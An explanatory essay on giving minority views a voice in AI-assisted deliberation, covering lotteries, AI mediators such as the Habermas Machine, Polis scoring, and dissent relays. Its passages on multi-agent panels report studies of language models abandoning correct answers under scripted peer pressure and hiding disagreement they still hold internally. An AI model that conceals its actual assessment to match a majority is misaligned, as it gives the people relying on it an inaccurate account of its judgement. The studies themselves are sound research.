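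In medical advice, a model's explanation can differ greatly from its choice. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. They gave the cases to 25 doctors and 12 models. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option.

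The models often acknowledged the values on both sides. But when the researchers put each case to a model ten times, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of the cases. The models' recommendations did not vary more on the cases that divided the doctors. A model's answers could therefore pass a test of Overton pluralism even if the model never recommended the minority's option.

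Chandak and colleagues also found that different models had different priorities, so patients who consult several models may get more than one recommendation. A hospital that uses only one model would apply that model's priorities to every patient.

An indivisible outcome can still be shared by lottery. The assistant could draw one of the 100 voters at random and do what that person wants, which is random dictatorship again. The 25 would get their way a quarter of the time on average. But two families with identical requests could get opposite answers, and the only reason for the difference would be chance.

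Repeated requests would also undermine the lottery. If each attempt has a 25% chance of refusal, someone who asks four times has only a 0.4% chance of being refused every time. If the numbers were reversed and only 25 voters wanted to release footage, someone who asked five times would still have a 76% chance of getting it. The lottery favours the side that wants to release footage unless the assistant keeps to its first draw. The town could instead draw once and apply the result to everyone, but then the losing side would get nothing until the next draw.

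Taking turns is more predictable than a lottery. If eight decisions come up in a year, the smaller side could decide two of them. With a lottery, it would have a 10% chance of deciding none. But whoever arranges the turns can give the minority the trivial decisions. Storable votes avoid this problem because the minority chooses which decisions to use its votes on. Turns also work badly when the effects of one side's choice outlast its turn. If the majority's turn comes first and the daughter sees the footage, refusing her access next month will not restore her father's privacy.

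Neither method suits requests where a single wrong answer could do great harm. If a quarter of the public wanted AI models to explain how to make a nerve agent, giving the instructions to one requester in four would soon amount to giving them to everyone, because recipients could share them.

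## Can a seat for dissent be built into AI-assisted deliberation?

A quota on a model's output applies after people have given their views. An organiser can also bring a model into the discussion, while the minority can still object. The model might draft statements for the group, argue against the majority, or replace the people with a panel of simulated delegates. How much the minority gains depends largely on whether its seat is held by one of its own members, by the software or by nobody.

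### A mediator that asks for objections

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

Each member first writes a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the software picks the best drafts in a simulated election that gives every member equal weight. The members then rank these drafts themselves and write private critiques of the winner. The software drafts revised statements from the critiques, and the members rank those too. They then choose between the best original and the best revision.

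Members preferred the revision 64 to 68% of the time. To see how far the statements leaned towards each side, Tessler and colleagues used software that places a text on a line between the "agree" and "disagree" positions. With the majority's opinions at 0 and the minority's at 1, the first statements averaged 0.29, which matched the minority's average share of its group, 29%. The revisions averaged 0.36. The researchers think the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to write critiques that pull the revision towards its side.

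The minority's members hold their own seat here, but nothing guarantees them the extra weight. Under the usual ranked-choice rules, a statement that three of five members rank first wins, whatever the other two think. The revisions won because enough people in the majority liked them. The measure also covers only a statement's position, not its reasons. "Cameras with safeguards" is closer to the minority's view than "cameras", but it still leaves out the objection about undressing in private.

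Although the text moved towards the minority view, people more often moved towards the majority. The majority side gained members in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority side in 20 to 26%. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise when people only read one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have caused the change. Mill would not have objected if good arguments had changed people's minds, but the experiment cannot show whether they did.

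The 2024 paper presents the weight of 0.36 as a defence against the tyranny of the majority, but *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), which Tessler co-wrote, describes it as a tendency to "over-weight" minority views. The better description depends on what the statement is for. A report on how the town is divided should keep the weight at 0.29, while a proposal that needs everyone's support may have to give minority views more weight.

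*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays a more basic criticism from Volpe (2025) that Habermas did not argue that discussion should aim at consensus, so software that searches for the most widely endorsed statement may have the wrong goal. The paper also says that participants should be able to trace and contest how a system represents their contributions. A dissenter who lost the ranking could then at least show that her critique was missing.

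Some people may not take part at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The participants saw nothing an AI mediator had written, so their reluctance might fade with experience. But people who object to cameras in bedrooms may well distrust AI too, and if they stay away, the mediator will have no critiques from them to give weight to.

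### Agreement across opposed groups

Polis, an online tool for large consultations, maps disagreement instead of writing a joint statement. *Habermolt* (2026), a proposal for AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, contrasts it on this point with the Habermas Machine, which produces a single text. Polis participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, and the software groups people who vote alike. A score called group-informed consensus then shows which statements have support in every group. To calculate a statement's score, the software adds one to the number of people in each group who agreed, divides that by the number who voted plus two, and multiplies the groups' results together.

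Suppose Polis divides the town into the 75 who want cameras and the 25 who object, and everyone votes on three statements.

| Statement | Agree, of the 75 | Agree, of the 25 | Agree, whole town | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The home should install cameras | 69 | 2 | 71% | 0.10 |
| People are entitled to undress in private | 6 | 24 | 30% | 0.08 |
| The home should publish its staffing levels | 60 | 20 | 80% | 0.62 |

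Either group can keep a statement off the consensus list, as in Calhoun's concurrent majority. This rule stops the 75 from presenting their view as the town's. But it also excludes the objection that only the 25 hold, so a council that read only the top of the list would learn about staffing levels but not privacy. Polis reduces this problem by also reporting the statements that distinguish each group.

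Community Notes, on the social network X, has no second list of that kind. Users write notes that add context to posts, and the site shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Suppose a post claims that nobody has ever misused footage from a care home, and a note links to a case where somebody did. If only the 25 rate the note helpful, other readers never see it, even though it is correct. The same rule protects the 25 from notes that only the 75 like.

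A minority also needs the software to recognise it as a group, and the software might not recognise the ten objectors who worry about staffing. Suppose everyone except those ten agrees with a statement that cameras will not lead to fewer carers. The statement scores 76/77 × 16/27, or 0.58, nearly as high as the one on staffing levels, because Polis counted the ten as part of a larger group that mostly agreed. With the ten as a third group, the score would have been below 0.1.

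### Software that argues with the majority

A junior employee who contradicts her managers may lose a promotion, a risk that software doesn't face. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee and Kim (2025) therefore designed a system that lets people send minority views privately to a language model, which rewords them and posts them as its own.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, with 96 people in South Korea split into 24 groups of four. They randomly made one member of each group a "junior" and the other three "seniors". The instructions steered seniors towards a safe choice of team leader or contractor and juniors towards a bold one. The seniors would also decide whether the junior got a bonus.

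Each group held one 20-minute text discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted its own counterargument after every eight messages, as in an earlier experiment with 12 similar groups, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025). In the other half, it also relayed the junior's private messages, and only the junior knew about this. The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a 1-to-7 scale.

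| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay made juniors feel less safe, although its purpose was to protect them. Interviews suggest this was partly because juniors saw the group dismiss their ideas. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Some juniors also found it hard to time their objections because they had to wait for the AI's next turn. Nemeth found that people discount a dissenter who may not mean what she says, and the relay made a junior's own objection look like that kind of dissent.

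Counterarguments without the relay made juniors more satisfied, partly because they no longer felt like the only ones who disagreed. But groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, and Lee and colleagues say the AI left decisions largely unchanged. Only 12 juniors tried each version, and they argued for a view the researchers had assigned them, so the effects could differ for people with real convictions and real managers.

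AI participants may be better at continuing to raise minority views than at persuading people to accept them. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), AI agents with different ethical outlooks joined science and engineering students in group discussions. Students said the agents kept raising less popular views without the social pressure a person would feel. One student thought that in a real class, social welfare students would have been discouraged because the engineers would not have listened to them. But this was a teaching exercise, so nobody lost anything by letting the agents talk.

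When the AI writes its own counterarguments, it takes the seat meant for the minority and may raise the wrong objection. In a debate about bedroom cameras, it could question the cost every eight messages and never mention privacy. The relay lets the junior member choose the objection, but she can't present it as her own.

### A dissenting agent on an AI panel

Developers sometimes have several copies of a model discuss a question before giving a joint answer. A town could set up such a panel and assign one or two copies to the minority's side. Those copies would have to keep their position when the others disagreed, and recent versions of Asch's experiment show that many do not.

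*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested models on factual statements they could complete correctly, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Three scripted agents then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the wrong answer 8% of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25%, Qwen3.6-27B 39% and Llama-3.1-8B 90%. These are small, downloadable models, and larger ones may switch less often. When Ni and Zou hid the model's own first answer from it, the rate for Qwen3.5-4B rose from 8% to 89%, so a panel should probably let a dissenting agent see its original statement.

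Ni and Zou also examined the models' internal activity for the unstated step, Spain. In three of the four models, agents that had switched still represented the original country. It was among the 100 most strongly indicated words 22 to 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated entity was. They caution that this is not the same as a belief, but it suggests that a unanimous panel can contain information that points to a different answer.

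A second dissenting seat may matter much more than the first. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-4o four other agents' answers to multiple-choice questions and varied how many of those answers were correct. GPT-4o got 5.6% of questions right when none of the other agents was correct, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. The researchers also caution against attributing every change of answer to conformity, because on questions that divided the agents, 37% of answers changed when an agent reconsidered without seeing the others' answers.

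Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a formula for when a few correct agents can win over the rest. Let c be the chance that an outnumbered agent states the majority's answer instead of its own. Let a be the chance that an agent which does this also adopts the answer privately, as measured by asking it separately. Let γ be how much more often visible disagreement moves agents towards the right answer than away from it. When few agents are right, each round of discussion multiplies their number by about

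1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

The correct minority grows when c, the share of the time that agents hide their disagreement, is below γ/(γ + a). If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the threshold is about 55%. With those values, the minority grows by 16% a round when agents hide their disagreement 40% of the time, and shrinks by 17% a round when they hide it 70% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on puzzles in which each agent held part of the evidence, like the students choosing a pilot. The further a group was above its threshold, the less discussion helped. Telling agents to answer honestly made them hide less and gain more from discussion, while telling them to value cohesion had the opposite effect. Switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning also helped, because reasoning models more often privately adopted the majority's answer. An organiser can therefore protect dissent partly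 through instructions, but an agent that states its disagreement may still fail to persuade the others.

The experiments above all used questions with right answers. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 710 moral disputes and 1,044 questions from the news, and gave each AI agent a starting position and some of the facts. After three rounds, the agents' positions had moved closer together. Facts that could change someone's judgement had also dropped out of the discussion, up to 72% of them with GPT-4.1 and 22 to 38% with Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5. The study counted only the facts agents wrote in each round, so they may have left some out to be brief. A councillor who read only the last round would still not see those facts.

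### A parliament of moral theories

Seats on a panel can also belong to moral theories instead of people. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose this for someone who is unsure which theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it seems to be true, then does what that parliament would choose. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* traces the idea to a 2009 proposal by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, in which the delegates bargain before they vote.

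Suppose the designer of the care home's AI assistant is 75% confident in a theory that puts safety first and 25% confident in one that puts dignity first. In a parliament of 100 delegates, 75 would represent the safety theory and 25 the dignity theory. When the daughter asks for footage of her father's bedroom, a majority vote would always release it. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If every delegate voted for their own theory's favourite, the assistant would release the footage with 75% probability, as if it had picked a delegate at random.

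Bargaining can improve on that lottery. Suppose releasing the footage scores 1 under the safety theory and 0 under the dignity theory, and refusing scores the reverse. A third option, in which a nurse watches the footage and reports to the daughter, scores 0.8 for safety and 0.6 for dignity. The lottery averages 0.75 for safety and 0.25 for dignity, so both groups of delegates do better with the third option, which is certain to win if all 100 vote for it. Under majority rule, the safety delegates would have no reason to accept 0.8 when they could get 1. Proportional chances give the minority bargaining power without letting it block every decision, as a veto would.

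When no compromise exists, chance still decides, so a theory with 1% of the delegates could determine one decision out of 100, however terrible the result by the other theories' standards. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, discusses dividing resources among the theories' favoured causes in proportion to each theory's share of the delegates. This avoids the lottery for a charity's budget, but not for a yes-or-no decision about one recording.

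A moral parliament allocates seats by the designer's confidence in each theory, not by how many people hold it, so it is not yet a viewpoint quota. If the designer is sure that dignity does not matter, the quarter of the town that thinks it does gets no delegates. The town could instead set the shares by poll, but it would still have to decide what each delegate would accept in a bargain. If language models played the delegates, they might give in to the majority as readily as the agents in Ni and Zou's experiment.

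### Can a model speak for a minority?

A model that fills a minority's seat must be able to represent the minority's views, but it may start with too narrow a range of views. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports that groups of AI agents begin a discussion with about a third of the diversity of opinion found in human groups. Mixing different models raised that diversity by nearly half, still far below the human level. If the agents barely differ at the start, the panel may have no minority view for a reserved seat to protect.

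Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, examined whether assigned views produce real disagreement. Seven agents, each told to favour a value such as security or simplicity, ranked policy options after a debate. Across 120 runs, Sela compared panels that used one model for every agent with panels that used a different model for each. Using different models made the agents' first choices cluster less on one option. A measure of this clustering fell from 70.9% to 46.1% for a child welfare question, and from 46.0% to 22.9% for a housing question.

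But disagreement between agents does not show that they represent their assigned values. Sela had a larger model score how well each agent's reasoning reflected its assigned value. Both sides reasoned faithfully in only about half of the conflicts between values. Three agents had the same value, security, but ran on different models. On the child welfare question, one scored about 0.97 out of 1, while another often drifted into arguments about performance and scored 0.59. Some of the variety therefore came from differences between the models. All seven were small models, and the scores depend on another model's judgement.

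Language models may also misrepresent the groups they are told to speak for. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared the answers of models playing members of 16 demographic groups with human answers. The models' answers often resembled what outsiders imagine a group's members would say more than what the members said themselves, and they varied less than the human answers. An agent told to speak for "older people who oppose the cameras" might give the reasons that younger supporters expect and leave out the worry about staffing.

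Models do better when they have material from a particular person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) based each agent on a two-hour interview with one participant. The agents matched people's answers to a standard social survey about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. That is impressive for a questionnaire, but it does not test whether an agent would maintain its position in an argument or predict which compromise the person would accept.

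The town's 25 objectors would still control the seat if they gave the interviews, read what their AI delegate said and could replace it. Control would pass to the developer if he or she wrote the delegate from a one-line description of them. The interviews would take 50 hours, and the town might find it easier to invite two of the objectors to the meeting.
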